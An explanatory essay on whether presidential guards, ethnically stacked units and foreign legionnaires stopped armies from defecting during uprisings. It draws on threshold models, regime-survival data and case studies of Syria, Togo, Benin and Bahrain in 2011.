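# Elite loyalist and ethnically stacked units: did they stop armies from defecting?

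## What a loyal core is, and what it would mean for it to stop defection

Many rulers build a loyal core, meaning units they rely on to stay loyal in a crisis. It can be a presidential guard, a division that recruits from the ruler's own sect or tribe, or a force of foreigners paid by the state. The regular forces are the rest of the army and police, often conscripts, whose loyalty in a crisis is uncertain.

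A core that obeys is clearly useful to a ruler who orders troops to clear crowds from the streets. It is much less clear whether having one keeps the rest of the army from defecting. Regular soldiers may be too afraid of the core to change sides, or they may resent its pay and promotions so much that they change sides sooner. Political scientists have argued for both effects, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 let them compare several armies.

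### Three kinds of core, and the danger rulers had in mind

A presidential guard is an elite unit that stays close to the ruler. Iraq's Republican Guard is one example. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how Saddam Hussein restaffed this small force in the capital with members of his Baath Party and, increasingly, with men from his home town of Tikrit.

Rulers create sectarian or tribal units through ethnic stacking, the practice of filling units or commands with members of the ruler's own ethnic or religious group. Allen and Brooks (2023), in *Unpacking “Stacking”*, complain that scholars use the term for distinct practices and neglect identities other than ethnic ones. The Saudi National Guard draws on tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929. A ruler who stacks a unit is usually betting on linked fate, the belief of a group's members that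 what happens to the ruler will happen to them.

The soldiers of a foreign-recruited force are legionnaires, whom Grasmeder (2021) defines in *Leaning on Legionnaires* as people who are neither citizens nor subjects of the government they fight for. Unlike mercenaries and contractors, they serve in the state's own armed forces under its chain of command. Bahrain's ruling family has relied on ethnic Baloch recruits to staff its security services for nearly a century, according to Lutfi in *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain’s Regime Stability*. Rulers count on these recruits being outsiders. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023) argue in *The Dictator’s Legionnaires* that foreigners lack strong ties to the local population, so they are loyal to whoever recruited and pays them.

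These kinds have long overlapped. The Ottoman Janissaries, for example, were both household troops and outsiders, whom the empire had kidnapped as Christian boys and forcibly converted to Islam.

Rulers who built such forces mostly feared a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. Quinlivan counts fifty-five attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Rulers who survived, several of whom had come to power through coups, turned to coup-proofing, which means arranging the armed forces so that no group of officers could overthrow them. One common method is counterbalancing, or keeping separate armed forces that the ruler can use against one another.

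Legionnaires fit this history less well. Grasmeder finds that states turn to them when they face a severe territorial threat or when domestic politics limits whom they can recruit. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch think legionnaires help personalist rulers against uprisings as well as coups.

A force that only has to stop a coup can be small. According to Quinlivan, it has to be loyal enough, large enough and close enough to fight disloyal troops near the few places that matter, such as the palace. It need not match the regular army in size or be able to beat it in a civil war. When Iraq went to war with Iran in 1980, the Republican Guard was only an oversized brigade. The regime committed that brigade to the battle for the Iranian city of Khorramshahr but sent one unit back to protect the capital.

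There is decent evidence that the method works for its original purpose, protecting leaders from coups. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) finds that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist them. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines 387 coup attempts and finds that plotters who capture the leader are significantly more likely to succeed, which is a good argument for guarding the leader.

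A mass uprising is a different problem, partly because of the number of troops needed to suppress it. Quinlivan estimates that security forces may need as many as 20 members per 1,000 inhabitants to impose order in an internal conflict, the level he gives for Ulster. He calculates that Syria's Alawites, the ruling family's religious community and about 12 percent of the population, could have supplied only 13.7 per 1,000 even if every Alawite man between 20 and 39 had joined the security forces. A ruler who faces revolt in many towns at once will therefore probably need the regular forces too, at a time when he has least reason to trust them.

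### Deserting, mutinying and changing sides

Soldiers can fail a ruler in several ways, and a loyal core may prevent one without preventing another. Deserters leave the forces to escape danger but don't join the other side. Mutiny is collective disobedience by soldiers who press demands without trying to seize power. Powell and Thyne give the example of Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over inferior food rations, which was a mutiny rather than a coup because nobody challenged the prime minister.

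Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, uses "defection" for soldiers who leave the state's forces to rebel openly against it, alone or with their unit. Some scholars also use the word for plain desertion, so figures from different studies are not always comparable. In Dworschak's narrow sense, defection differs from a coup in ways that matter for a loyal core. Coup plotters need tight coordination, aim at the centre of power, and usually want to keep the army intact under their own command. A soldier can defect alone, but needs an opposition to join. Defectors often leave from the periphery, far from any guard in the capital.

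A second classification, from Albrecht and Ohl's *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016), sorts the same behaviour by how soldiers respond to an order to suppress a crowd. They can exit by staying in the barracks or going into exile, resist by fighting for the challenger or staging a coup, or remain loyal and use force for the regime. Desertion counts as exit and defection as resistance. Mutiny doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, since mutineers refuse orders but want to keep their jobs.

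Whether the Egyptian army defected in 2011 depends on how defection is defined. Dworschak treats it as a prime example of a military that sided with protesters. Albrecht, summarising the research for Washington Post readers in *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*, asks whether soldiers in the early days had joined the demonstrations or whether many were only refusing to use force. If they were only refusing, that was exit, and a strict count of defectors would exclude them.

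The distinction between defection and desertion matters when judging loyal cores. A core might frighten soldiers out of joining the rebels, but they might go home instead. Defection would fall and the opposition would gain nobody, but the ruler would still be short of soldiers.

Albrecht and Ohl add that the military rarely decides as a single body. Top commanders tend to stay loyal early in an uprising because their positions are comfortable and the outcome of defecting is unclear. Their subordinates have less to lose from a change of regime, and they do the shooting and get shot at. But they can act on their preferences only where superiors cannot easily watch and punish them. So lower-ranking soldiers may defect while their commanders stay loyal, or a general may defect with his whole division.

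### How defection spreads, and a worked example

A defection cascade is defection that spreads because each departure makes the next one safer or more attractive. Dworschak describes soldiers as reluctant to fight on the losing side, and so inclined to join the government's opponents once they conclude that it will fall. Each unit that defects makes that outcome seem more likely and leaves fewer loyal troops to punish the next unit that does.

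The standard tool for analyzing such processes comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) covers riots, strikes and similar choices, where the drawbacks of acting depend on how many others act. He gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person sees more benefits than drawbacks in joining. Given everyone's thresholds, one can calculate where the process stops.

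Suppose an army has 100 units. Twenty form the core and never defect. The other 80 are regular units with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 79, where a unit's threshold is the number of other units that must defect before it does. The unit with threshold 0 defects first, which leads the unit with threshold 1 to defect. Those two defections lead the unit with threshold 2 to follow, and the process continues until all 80 regular units have defected. The whole core stays loyal but doesn't prevent any of these defections.

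If the regular units now fear the core, each waits for one more defection than before, so their thresholds run from 1 to 80. No unit has a threshold of 0, so none defects first. The ruler keeps all 100 units, even though the regular ones may think no better of him.

The last factor is the regular units' resentment of the core's better pay and equipment, which lowers each of their thresholds by one. This offsets the effect of their fear, so the thresholds again run from 0 to 79 and all 80 units leave.

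In symbols, let *n* be the number of units that have defected so far, and F(*n*) the number whose threshold is *n* or lower. At the next step the number of defectors is F(*n*), and the cascade stops when F(*n*) = *n*. With thresholds from 0 to 79, F(*n*) = *n* + 1 until all 80 units have defected, so each step adds one more defector. With thresholds from 1 to 80, F(0) = 0, so the cascade never begins.

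The core behaves the same way in all three versions, so its loyalty can't be used to tell whether it stopped the cascade. That depends on its net effect on the other 80 units. A ruler can try to raise their thresholds by attaching loyal troops to doubtful units as supervisors, or by sending the core to attack units that change sides. He can also keep doubtful units in barracks and use the core in their place, so that fewer soldiers have to choose whether to defect. Seeing the core stay loyal may also persuade others that the regime will survive.

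The effect also depends on which units the core frightens. With the original thresholds, if the core frightens only one unit, raising its threshold from 40 to 41, the first 40 units still defect. No remaining unit will defect after only 40 defections, so the cascade stops with half the regular army still in place. This is a version of Granovetter's example, in which all 100 people in a crowd riot, but changing one person's threshold leaves only one rioter.

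These numbers are illustrative. Nobody observes the threshold of a real brigade, and its officers may not know it. The model also assumes that every unit sees exactly how many others have defected and that no defecting unit returns. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to slight changes in the thresholds, so real cascades are probably less sensitive to such changes than this example suggests.

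### Four outcomes

"Did the core work?" can mean several things, so it helps to ask four questions of every case:

- Did the core itself stay loyal?
- Did fewer individuals leave other units?
- Did whole units stop changing sides?
- Did the regime survive?

The answers can differ. In the example, the core is loyal throughout, but the ruler may still lose every other unit. It also matters whether an army loses individuals or whole units. A thousand conscripts who desert one at a time weaken an army but leave its command and most of its heavy weapons in place, whereas a brigade that follows its commander to the other side can take its weapons and organisation with it. Albrecht draws this contrast between Syria, where mass departures from the lower ranks weakened the army without destroying its structure, and Yemen, where entire units defected and the coercive apparatus virtually dissolved.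 Regime survival is the easiest outcome to observe but the weakest evidence about the core, because regimes last or fall for many reasons besides the conduct of their soldiers.

### Why a causal answer is hard to get

If a loyal core stopped defection, then presumably fewer soldiers left than would have without it, but nobody can rerun an uprising with the guard removed. The threshold model makes the comparison even harder, because an army that held together may have been full of willing soldiers or one more unit's defection away from collapse, and the two look the same from outside. Granovetter warns that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does.

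Comparing countries does not solve this problem, because rulers do not create loyal cores at random. A ruler who expects trouble has more reason to build a large one. If his army then breaks up, resentment of the core may have caused the break-up, or he may have built the core because he expected the break-up. Dworschak acknowledges a problem of this sort: the population's hostility and the outside support available to each side may shape the security forces from the outset and also affect the likelihood of defection. He reasonably adjusts for this with rough indicators, such as whether a campaign was violent and whether either side had external support, but these do not measure a ruler's private fears. The bias could also run the other way, since a rich ruler can afford both to fund a lavish guard and to keep the rest of the army content.

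Studies of defection during uprisings may also miss some of the greatest successes of loyal cores. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch argue that foreign recruits deter uprisings by signalling that the security forces will shoot. If that is right, researchers can observe only the crises in which the core had already failed to deter the public.

Foreign intervention is another reason it is hard to judge a loyal core's effect. Outside troops or aircraft can save a regime whose own army is falling apart, or defeat one whose core is still fighting. The prospect of intervention also affects soldiers' expectations before any fighting. Dworschak cites the East German uprising of 1989, where Gorbachev's decision not to intervene spurred large-scale defections. The same security forces had changed their estimate of who would win.

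Because there are so few clean comparisons, much depends on evidence from inside each case: who gave which orders, whether units left before or after the core moved against them, and what soldiers said about why they stayed. Albrecht and Ohl interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. Such interviews can reveal fear or resentment that a count of defections cannot, though soldiers who changed sides have good reason to remember their motives as better than they were.

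## Why the core itself stays loyal: shared identity, fear and privilege

The worked example assumed that the twenty core units would never defect. Real rulers have to give those soldiers reasons to stay while others are leaving, and most rely on several at once. They put relatives in command, pay and equip the core better than the rest of the army, recruit it from their own community, and benefit from its members' fear of whoever would take over. Some of these reasons weaken when a ruler looks likely to lose and most needs the core's loyalty.

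### Relatives, pay and housing

Relatives make attractive commanders because a new government would be unlikely to trust them. In Syria, which the Assad family ruled until 2024, a cousin of President Bashar al-Assad led one of the paramilitary units known as shabiha, according to Texas Public Radio's *A Defection Hints At Cracks Among Syria's Alawites*. But a family is too small to staff a division, and its members and allies can fall out. In autumn 2012, a member of another elite Alawite family reportedly shot this cousin in Qardaha, the Assads' ancestral village. Yemen's ruling network of relatives and tribal allies split in 2011.

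Researchers disagree about how much dynastic rule contributes to loyalty. Reviewing the literature in *Military Defection in the MENA Region*, van den Berg (2019) reports that Brownlee, Masoud and Reynolds linked hereditary rule and oil wealth to survival in the Arab uprisings. A dynasty has decades to build bonds with its officers, and oil revenue helps pay them. Albrecht compared Egypt and Syria and concluded that personal bonds and a similar social background ensured loyalty, while hereditary succession did not.

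Privileges keep soldiers loyal only if they would lose those privileges if the ruler fell. Egypt's army had large business interests under Hosni Mubarak, but van den Berg cites Varol's argument that officers expected to lose their privileges if Mubarak's reform-minded son Gamal succeeded him. The privileges therefore gave the army a reason to let the Mubaraks fall.

Syria's rulers tied the benefits more closely to themselves. Small Wars Journal's *All the King's Men* describes Dahiet al-Assad, a suburb where the regime housed officers who were either Alawites, like the Assads, or proven supporters. Their benefits depended on the regime's survival rather than on their status as state employees, so even an officer willing to serve another government might have lost his home if the regime fell.

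Living apart also led these officers to see other Syrians as a personal threat, and other Syrians grew suspicious of them in return, according to research by Khaddour cited in the article. A privilege meant to reward loyalty therefore also produced fear, which makes it hard to say how much each motive contributed. Silverman, in *The Arab Military in the Arab Spring*, compares Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria on five factors, including ethnic favouritism and patronage, and rejects single-cause explanations.

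### Rewarding individuals or favouring a group

McLauchlin (2010), in *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion*, contrasts two strategies for keeping soldiers loyal. A ruler can use individual incentives, rewarding or punishing each soldier for his own conduct, or ethnic preference, treating soldiers as loyal or disloyal according to their group. Syria's government used both. Its individual punishments included executing soldiers who shirked orders to suppress demonstrations, which Carnegie Endowment (2015) dates to as early as April 2011.

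The difference matters because promised rewards and punishments have little effect on a soldier who expects the regime to fall soon. Suppose he thinks it will survive with probability *p*. If it survives, he is better off by *a* for having stayed, counting both his pay and the punishment he avoided. If it falls, he is better off by *b* for having left in time. He stays as long as *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). When *a* and *b* are equal, he leaves once he thinks the regime is more likely to fall than to survive.

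Soldiers whose loyalty depends on individual incentives therefore have to keep judging how strong the regime is, and McLauchlin argues that a rebellion can set off a self-fulfilling prophecy of collapse. This is a defection cascade, in which each departure lowers the remaining soldiers' estimate of *p* in the formula.

Ethnic preference gives the two groups different values of *a* and *b*. Members of the favoured group expect little from a new government, which would probably distrust them even if they changed sides early, so their *b* is small. If *b* is a ninth of *a*, they stay until the regime's chances fall below 10 percent. Soldiers from the excluded group can't expect much promotion and are under suspicion anyway, so their *a* is small. If *a* is a ninth of *b*, they leave once the regime's chances fall below 90 percent.

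The numbers are invented, but they lead to McLauchlin's conclusion. A rebellion by the excluded group may draw away soldiers of that group, but not soldiers of the favoured one. The ruler probably loses these excluded soldiers sooner than he otherwise would, but in return defection tends not to spread beyond them.

McLauchlin illustrates this with three rebellions, which van den Berg lists as the Muslim Brotherhood's uprising in Syria (1977–82), Jordan's civil war (1970) and the Iranian revolution (1978–79). The governments of Syria and Jordan, which favoured Alawites and East Jordanians respectively, survived, while the shah of Iran lost his army and his throne. That fits the theory, but the rebellions also differed in size. Iran's was a nationwide revolution, whereas the Brotherhood's revolt had a stronghold in one city, Hama. In February 1982 the Syrian regime attacked the city and probably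 killed tens of thousands of people, according to the Doha Institute's *Why Most Syrian Officers Remain Loyal to Assad*.

In Syria's army in 2011, Alawites made up roughly four-fifths of the officer corps, by the Doha Institute's estimate, though they were a small minority of the population. Van den Berg cites Nepstad's finding that most of those who defected were Sunni soldiers. The divide between the favoured and the excluded was thus largely one between officers and conscripts, which helps explain how the army could lose so many men and keep its command.

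### Why some ruling minorities hold together

Alsaadi (2025), in *Unconditional Loyalty*, argues that whether an ethnically stacked army has a dependable core depends on whom the regime excludes, not only on whom it favours. The argument rests on linked fate, an idea Alsaadi takes from Michael Dawson's work on African American politics. People use their group's standing as a shortcut for judging their own interests, so even a poor member of a ruling minority, with no job or house from the regime, may expect to suffer if it falls.

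Alsaadi thinks this fear is strongest where the excluded people form a single majority, because a free election would almost certainly hand them the government. Where the excluded belong to many groups, no single group can rule alone, and members of the old regime can hope to find coalition partners. In 1992, for example, Malawi's rulers agreed to elections, expecting to split the opposition vote and keep some influence.

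Alsaadi tested the idea on 355 authoritarian regimes that held power at some point between 1900 and 2015. The study classed a regime as a minority regime if it recruited its security forces along ethnic lines and its leaders came from a dominant group with less than 45 percent of the ethnically relevant population. Seventy-one regimes qualified, but only 17 of them excluded a single, fairly homogeneous group that made up more than half of that population, according to the appendix to *Unconditional Loyalty*. Those 17 ruled 12 countries, including Syria, Bahrain, Jordan, Iraq, Rwanda, Togo and apartheid South Africa.

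Alsaadi then compared these 17 regimes with other autocracies, using a second dataset for the campaigns that tried to overthrow them:

| Measure | Minority regimes that exclude a single majority | Other authoritarian regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Survival for 25 years (1900–2015) | 58% | 25% |
| Breakdown in a given year (1900–2015) | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Success of a challenge to the regime (1945–2013) | 0.9% | 6.5% |
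| Major elite defections during a challenge (1945–2013) | 3.6% | 11.5% |

Challenges to these regimes were thus about one-seventh as likely to succeed. The two survival measures are also consistent. A regime with a constant 2.1 percent annual risk of breakdown would have about a 59 percent chance of lasting 25 years (0.979²⁵). At a 5.6 percent annual risk, the chance would be about 24 percent (0.944²⁵).

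The remaining 54 minority regimes had also stacked their security forces, but they had no statistically significant advantage over other autocracies. This suggests that recruiting from the ruler's own group does not by itself make a regime last.

Seventeen regimes is a small sample, so Alsaadi tests the result in several ways. The advantage persists in a second dataset of autocracies, which splits several of the regimes in two and so counts more breakdowns. It also persists, at 4.2 percentage points a year, when the seventeen regimes are matched with autocracies of similar wealth, population and colonial history. Alsaadi added Bahrain by hand because the source data omitted it, but leaving it out does not change the results. Alsaadi acknowledges that these checks cannot rule out unmeasured causes.

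However, regime survival doesn't measure defection. Syria's regime was still in power when the data ended in 2015, so it counts as a survivor even though thousands of soldiers had left its army. The elite defection measure comes closer, but it only records whether a campaign brought major defections among state elites, a group that includes more than army officers. It would miss a mass departure of conscripts. The table also doesn't show whether any guard or favoured division stayed loyal.

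The data also end before Assad's fall in December 2024. Including the fall would not lower the 25-year survival rate, since the regime had passed 25 years long before. Alsaadi notes that the regime lasted 54 years, against an average of 15 for authoritarian regimes. The fall is a bigger problem for the word "unconditional" in the title.

### What Bahrainis said about Sunni loyalty

To learn whether fear kept people loyal, which statistics on regimes can't show, Alsaadi interviewed 25 people in Bahrain, Lebanon and London about Bahrain's 2011 uprising, when protesters mostly from the Shia majority challenged a Sunni monarchy. Several interviewees remembered Sunni neighbours and friends who had struggled for money and criticised the government but became its firm supporters once the protests began. Sunni parties stayed loyal too, although the government often cut their funds and barred some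 of their candidates. If privilege explained this loyalty, one would expect poorer and less connected Sunnis to have been readier to protest.

Interviewees also described how the community punished dissent. One activist from a Sunni background said his family stopped speaking to him and relatives called him a traitor. Others found rubbish dumped outside their homes, apparently by loyalist neighbours. A Sunni officer who defected would presumably have faced the same treatment, losing his family and neighbourhood as well as his career. This would have given him another reason to stay, without the ruler having to pay for it.

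The opposition tried to reassure Sunnis. Most of its traditional factions asked for a share of power under a constitutional monarchy rather than full majority rule, and protesters chanted that they were neither Sunni nor Shia. This did not work, and one interviewee called the effort "futile". Moderate demands may have failed because a group with about 70 percent of the population can promise restraint today and still outvote everyone else once it has the chance.

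These interviews are better evidence about civilians than about soldiers. The appendix describes the interviewees as activists, journalists, intellectuals, party members and NGO staff, and mentions no soldiers. Many interviewees belonged to the opposition, and people on the losing side may find it easier to believe that nothing they offered could have worked.

Albrecht explains the Bahraini army's obedience differently. In American University in Cairo's *Syrian, Yemen and Bahrain Show Patrimonial Military Not Always “Loyal”*, he attributes it less to the army's ethnic makeup than to its complex organisation and the system for monitoring it. He adds that the army included many foreign soldiers, and Bahraini Sunnis' fear of Shia rule can't explain their loyalty. Alsaadi describes the army, police and intelligence services as exclusively Sunni, so the army had hardly any Shia soldiers who might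 have defected. That alone could have kept the army together, even if Sunni solidarity had been weaker than the interviews suggest.

### Togo and Benin

Pro-democracy movements rose against military rulers in two neighbouring West African countries, Benin in 1989–90 and Togo in 1990–93, but only Benin's army defected. *A Question of Trust* (Morency-Laflamme 2018) finds that loyalist stacking gave a core of Togo's soldiers a strong stake in the regime, whereas counterbalancing left open the possibility that soldiers would ally with the opposition, as they did in Benin.

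President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo recruited and promoted soldiers from his own ethnic group, the Kabyè, who made up about a tenth of the population. He could then use the army to weaken and divide the opposition without mass defection, as Morency-Laflamme shows in *Weathering the Storm*. In Benin, where no ethnic group dominated the armed forces, an estimated 90 percent of military personnel had stopped supporting President Mathieu Kérékou by around the time of the 1990 national conference.

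Togo and Benin fit Alsaadi's theory, which places Togo among the 17 regimes that exclude a single majority and gives Benin as an example of a fragmented country. But the coding of Togo is open to question. The appendix calls the Ewe of the south an excluded majority, but its account of Togo gives no population share for them, though it gives one for the Hausa in Niger and the Hutu in Burundi. If the Ewe are only the largest of several minorities, Togo is a fragmented country whose army stayed loyal, which is evidence against the theory.

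Morency-Laflamme also gives weight to how the opposition treated soldiers. Togo's national conference called for the forced retirement of many senior officers, the arrest of some who were close to Eyadéma, and a complete overhaul of army recruitment. Kabyè officers could see from these resolutions what they stood to lose, regardless of the size of the Ewe population. Morency-Laflamme argues that soldiers were more likely to ally with an opposition movement that was united and nonviolent, had leaders with social ties to the military, and made promises that recognised soldiers' interests.

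Togo and Benin differed in ethnic makeup, in how their rulers controlled the army and in what their oppositions did, so comparing the two countries can't show how much each of these causes mattered. But Bahrain's case suggests that promises alone are not enough. Promises probably work better in a country like Benin, where no group could expect to govern alone and break them.

### Defectors from inside the favoured group

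If the ethnic boundary limits defection, soldiers from the favoured group should rarely defect, and those who do should bring few others with them. In October 2012 an Alawite colonel, Zubayda Almiqi, announced in a YouTube video that she was leaving Assad's army and joining the rebels. Texas Public Radio treated this as highly unusual, even after 19 months of revolt and with officer defections increasing. She had a desk job in the military bureaucracy, and her departure embarrassed the regime but took no combat unit out of its army.

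The same report shows that whether other Alawites followed her example had little to do with whether they liked Assad. Habib Saleh, an Alawite dissident who supported her, estimated that the fighting had already killed more than 6,000 members of the sect, and said families were asking why they should kill for the Assads. Another dissident said most Alawites supported the regime "even if they don't like it", because they believed only the regime could protect them.

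The rebels gave them few reasons to think otherwise. They accepted Almiqi, but the Sunni-led opposition generally distrusted Alawites. The International Crisis Group warned that a wider conflict was almost certain if the opposition tried to destroy the regime without planning to include Alawites as real partners afterwards. In the formula, *b* stayed small for an Alawite officer even as his opinion of the regime got worse, and the rebels' acceptance of one colonel was probably too little to raise it.

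Minority rule can also make the fear more justified over time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the dangers Alawites faced after Assad's fall partly to years of war and decades of minority rule. Each time a regime uses a community to suppress everyone else, people in that community have more reason to fear what will happen if the regime falls, whether or not they took part. By November 2023, Syria in Transition (2023) was reporting that Alawites wanted to escape the "cage" the Assads had put them in.

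A ruling minority's fear can also decline. In Taiwan, mainland Chinese made up about 14 percent of the population but dominated the Kuomintang, which excluded the local majority for decades. Alsaadi attributes Taiwan's later democratisation partly to alliances across the ethnic line and to growing divisions within the majority, which made it look less like a single bloc waiting to take over.

Shared identity is therefore most likely to keep a core loyal when its members expect one hostile group to replace them and disbelieve any promise of safety. It is less likely to do so when power would pass to a coalition, or when soldiers trust allies on the other side. Even in the strongest case, the core has to believe that the regime can still win. A soldier who expects nothing from the rebels has a reason to fight while *p*, the regime's chance of winning, is well above zero, but once it is close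 to zero, fighting on only adds the risk of being killed. In the London Review of Books' *We Were Tricked*, an Alawite from the coastal town of Jableh says that in Assad's final hours his community dropped its weapons and did not fight for him.

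## Replacing unreliable troops: Bahrain and its foreign recruits

A ruler who doubts some of his soldiers can try to win them over or frighten them. He can also avoid needing them by keeping the group he distrusts out of the armed forces long before a crisis and recruiting favoured citizens and foreigners instead. When he then sends his forces against crowds, the people who would probably refuse the order are not among them. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy came close to doing this in full. Its army and police obeyed in 2011 when it faced a mass uprising, mostly of the Shia majority.

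Replacing troops can reduce refusals without making any soldier more loyal or more afraid. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 percent of soldiers from the protesting community would refuse to fire on a crowd, but only 1 percent of other soldiers would. In a country where that community is 70 percent of the population, a representative force of 1,000 would contain 213 refusers. If the community supplied only 4 percent of the force, it would contain about 22, a reduction of nine-tenths. The second force would also have far fewer soldiers who might start a cascade of defections.

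### Who served

Bahrain's rulers excluded Shia from the army in stages. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch link the policy to a coup attempt in 1981 and an uprising in the mid-1990s. *Sectarian Discrimination and Extremism in Bahrain's Security Forces*, a paper by ADHRB, an advocacy group critical of the government, says the army pushed out most of its remaining Shia during the 1990s through early retirement or transfers to other public jobs. The paper also cites a leaked American cable from 2006, in which King Hamad said Bahrain had to worry about the loyalty of Shia with ties to Iran.

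The best evidence for the exclusion of Shia is a 2009 survey by the political scientist Justin Gengler. None of the Shia in his random sample reported working for the police or armed forces, compared with 17 percent of working Sunni men. But a sample can miss a small minority, and ADHRB cites 2015 estimates that Shia held 2 to 5 percent of all security posts. Their share was higher in the interior ministry, perhaps 10 percent of staff, mostly in administrative jobs.

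After the uprising, the king appointed an independent commission, led by the lawyer Cherif Bassiouni, to investigate it. The commission's report (hosted by Article 19, 2021) describes the forces that took part. The Bahrain Defence Force, the regular military, had about 12,000 personnel. The riot police belonged to the Public Security Forces, under the interior ministry. The National Guard, a separate force founded in 1997, had three brigades of around 400 and normally guarded important facilities. The National Security Agency gathered intelligence and, from 2008, could arrest people.

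Rank in these forces largely depended on origin. Pakistani members told the researcher K.T. Abdulhameed in 2012 that native Bahrainis were the officers, naturalised citizens came below them, and foreigners filled the bottom ranks. Members of the ruling family held many of the most senior posts. Bahrain therefore had hardly any troops whose loyalty was in doubt.

A small minority can rarely staff a core that large. Bahrain had 1.2 million residents in 2011 (al-Shehabi 2011, *Demography and Bahrain's Unrest*), so by Quinlivan's yardstick of 20 personnel per 1,000 residents, it needed about 24,000 to impose order. Defence analysts had counted a little over 21,000 in 2006, and ADHRB thinks the total later grew by at least several thousand. Foreign recruits helped Bahrain get near the yardstick without arming the majority.

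### How Bahrain recruited abroad

Under Grasmeder's definition, a Pakistani policeman in Bahrain stops being a legionnaire when he receives a Bahraini passport, even though his background and job stay the same. Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025) point out in *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* that the definition also excludes allied soldiers and officers on loan from their own armies, so the Saudi troops who entered Bahrain in 2011 were not legionnaires.

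Bahrain recruits some of its foreign soldiers through the Baloch, whose home region is divided between Iran, Pakistan and Afghanistan. In 1923 the ruling family asked the British to bring a military unit from Muscat, in Oman, and learned only after it arrived that most of the men were Baloch. Lutfi, who did fieldwork in Bahrain, found that commanders short of men have regularly asked Baloch soldiers to bring in others since then. Many of the most important recruiters were low-ranking soldiers who worked as drivers, gardeners or cooks in senior officers' homes. They had contacts in Baloch communities around the Indian Ocean, so no single foreign government could cut off the supply of recruits. When a separatist war restricted recruitment from Pakistani Balochistan in the 1970s, Bahrain hired Baloch from elsewhere. A recruit who disobeyed would presumably have embarrassed the man who had vouched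 for him.

Bahrain also hired through foreign institutions. In March 2011, advertisements in Pakistani media sought men with army or police experience, including anti-riot instructors, for Bahrain's National Guard. The Fauji Foundation, a conglomerate with close ties to Pakistan's army, handled the hiring, according to Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain’s crackdown*. Other recruits came from Jordan, Yemen, Syria and Iraq, and nearly all were Sunni.

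The terms of service gave foreign recruits strong reasons to obey. They could hope for citizenship, which other migrants can rarely obtain, and for priority in housing, often in compounds apart from Bahraini towns. Promotion depended largely on naturalisation, and ADHRB notes that a recruit who was not yet a citizen risked deportation if he disobeyed an order.

However, not all of the foreign recruits were isolated from Bahraini society. Baloch soldiers mostly chose to live in crowded districts of the capital, Manama, and Lutfi describes some who married into Sunni Arab families and became almost indistinguishable from them.

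### How many foreigners there were

The government does not publish the makeup of its forces. The available estimates differ in quality and often count different things.

| Estimate | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born Sunnis in the Defence Force | up to 50% | ADHRB, from press articles and confidential sources |
| Baloch in the army's rank and file | about 40% | Lutfi, from "some estimates" |
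| Foreign nationals in the interior ministry, early 2011 | about 40% | a pro-government news outlet, which ADHRB cites |
| Pakistanis in the security forces, 2011 | at least 30% | press claim: the activist Nabeel Rajab, to Al Jazeera |
| Pakistanis hired in spring 2011 | at least 2,500 | press claim: unnamed sources of Al Jazeera |
| Pakistanis in the security forces, 2014 | over 10,000 | press claim: a Pakistani newspaper, which ADHRB cites |
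| Naturalised Sunnis in the whole population | 50,000 to 200,000 | al-Shehabi, from a range of unnamed estimates |

These figures can't be added together, because a Baloch soldier from Pakistan with a Bahraini passport might appear in several rows. He would also be missing from any count of foreign nationals. Rajab, a prominent critic of the government, said he did not know the exact number of new recruits. The interior ministry figure is perhaps the most credible, since a pro-government outlet had little reason to exaggerate it, but it covers clerks as well as riot police.

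Naturalisation is the most disputed subject. The highest estimate would make naturalised Sunnis about a third of citizens. In 2006 Salah al-Bandar, a consultant to the government, leaked documents that purported to describe a secret plan to limit the influence of Shia opposition groups. Critics say the government used citizenship to shrink the Shia majority. ADHRB estimates that 100,000 or more Sunnis were naturalised over 15 to 20 years. The entire security apparatus was far smaller than that, so most of them were not soldiers at any one time. It is fairly safe to say that foreign-born men made up a large part of the forces, but it is unclear whether they were a third or a half.

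### February and March 2011

Activists called demonstrations for 14 February 2011, the tenth anniversary of a reform charter that voters had approved overwhelmingly. Protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in Manama. The Public Security Forces led the first operation to clear it, while plain-clothes agents of the National Security Agency were active nearby. The assault killed four protesters and injured hundreds, according to Refworld's *Events of 2011*.

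The Defence Force then occupied the roundabout with tanks and armoured vehicles, alongside police units. On 18 February soldiers and security forces fired live ammunition and rubber bullets at peaceful protesters marching towards it, and fatally wounded Abd al-Ridha Bu Hameed.

The next day the authorities ordered the forces to withdraw, and the protesters came back. The crown prince promised on television that they could demonstrate there without arrest or attack. They gathered at the roundabout and elsewhere for four weeks. The troops had left on orders, one day after soldiers shot at a crowd, so their withdrawal was not a refusal to shoot.

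On 14 March about 1,000 troops arrived from Saudi Arabia and the Gulf emirates with dozens of military vehicles, PBS reported. They belonged to the Peninsula Shield, the joint force of the Gulf monarchies. The next day the king declared a State of National Safety, a form of emergency rule, and put the commander-in-chief of the Defence Force in charge of restoring order.

Bahrain's own forces cleared the roundabout on 16 March. The Public Security Forces again took the lead, with Defence Force units beside them, and the Defence Force commander directed the operation. One National Guard brigade protected the rear. According to the commission, the Guard played mainly a supporting role throughout the crackdown, guarding buildings and manning checkpoints, whereas Al Jazeera placed it at the forefront. The commission had access to the agencies involved, so its account is probably more reliable.

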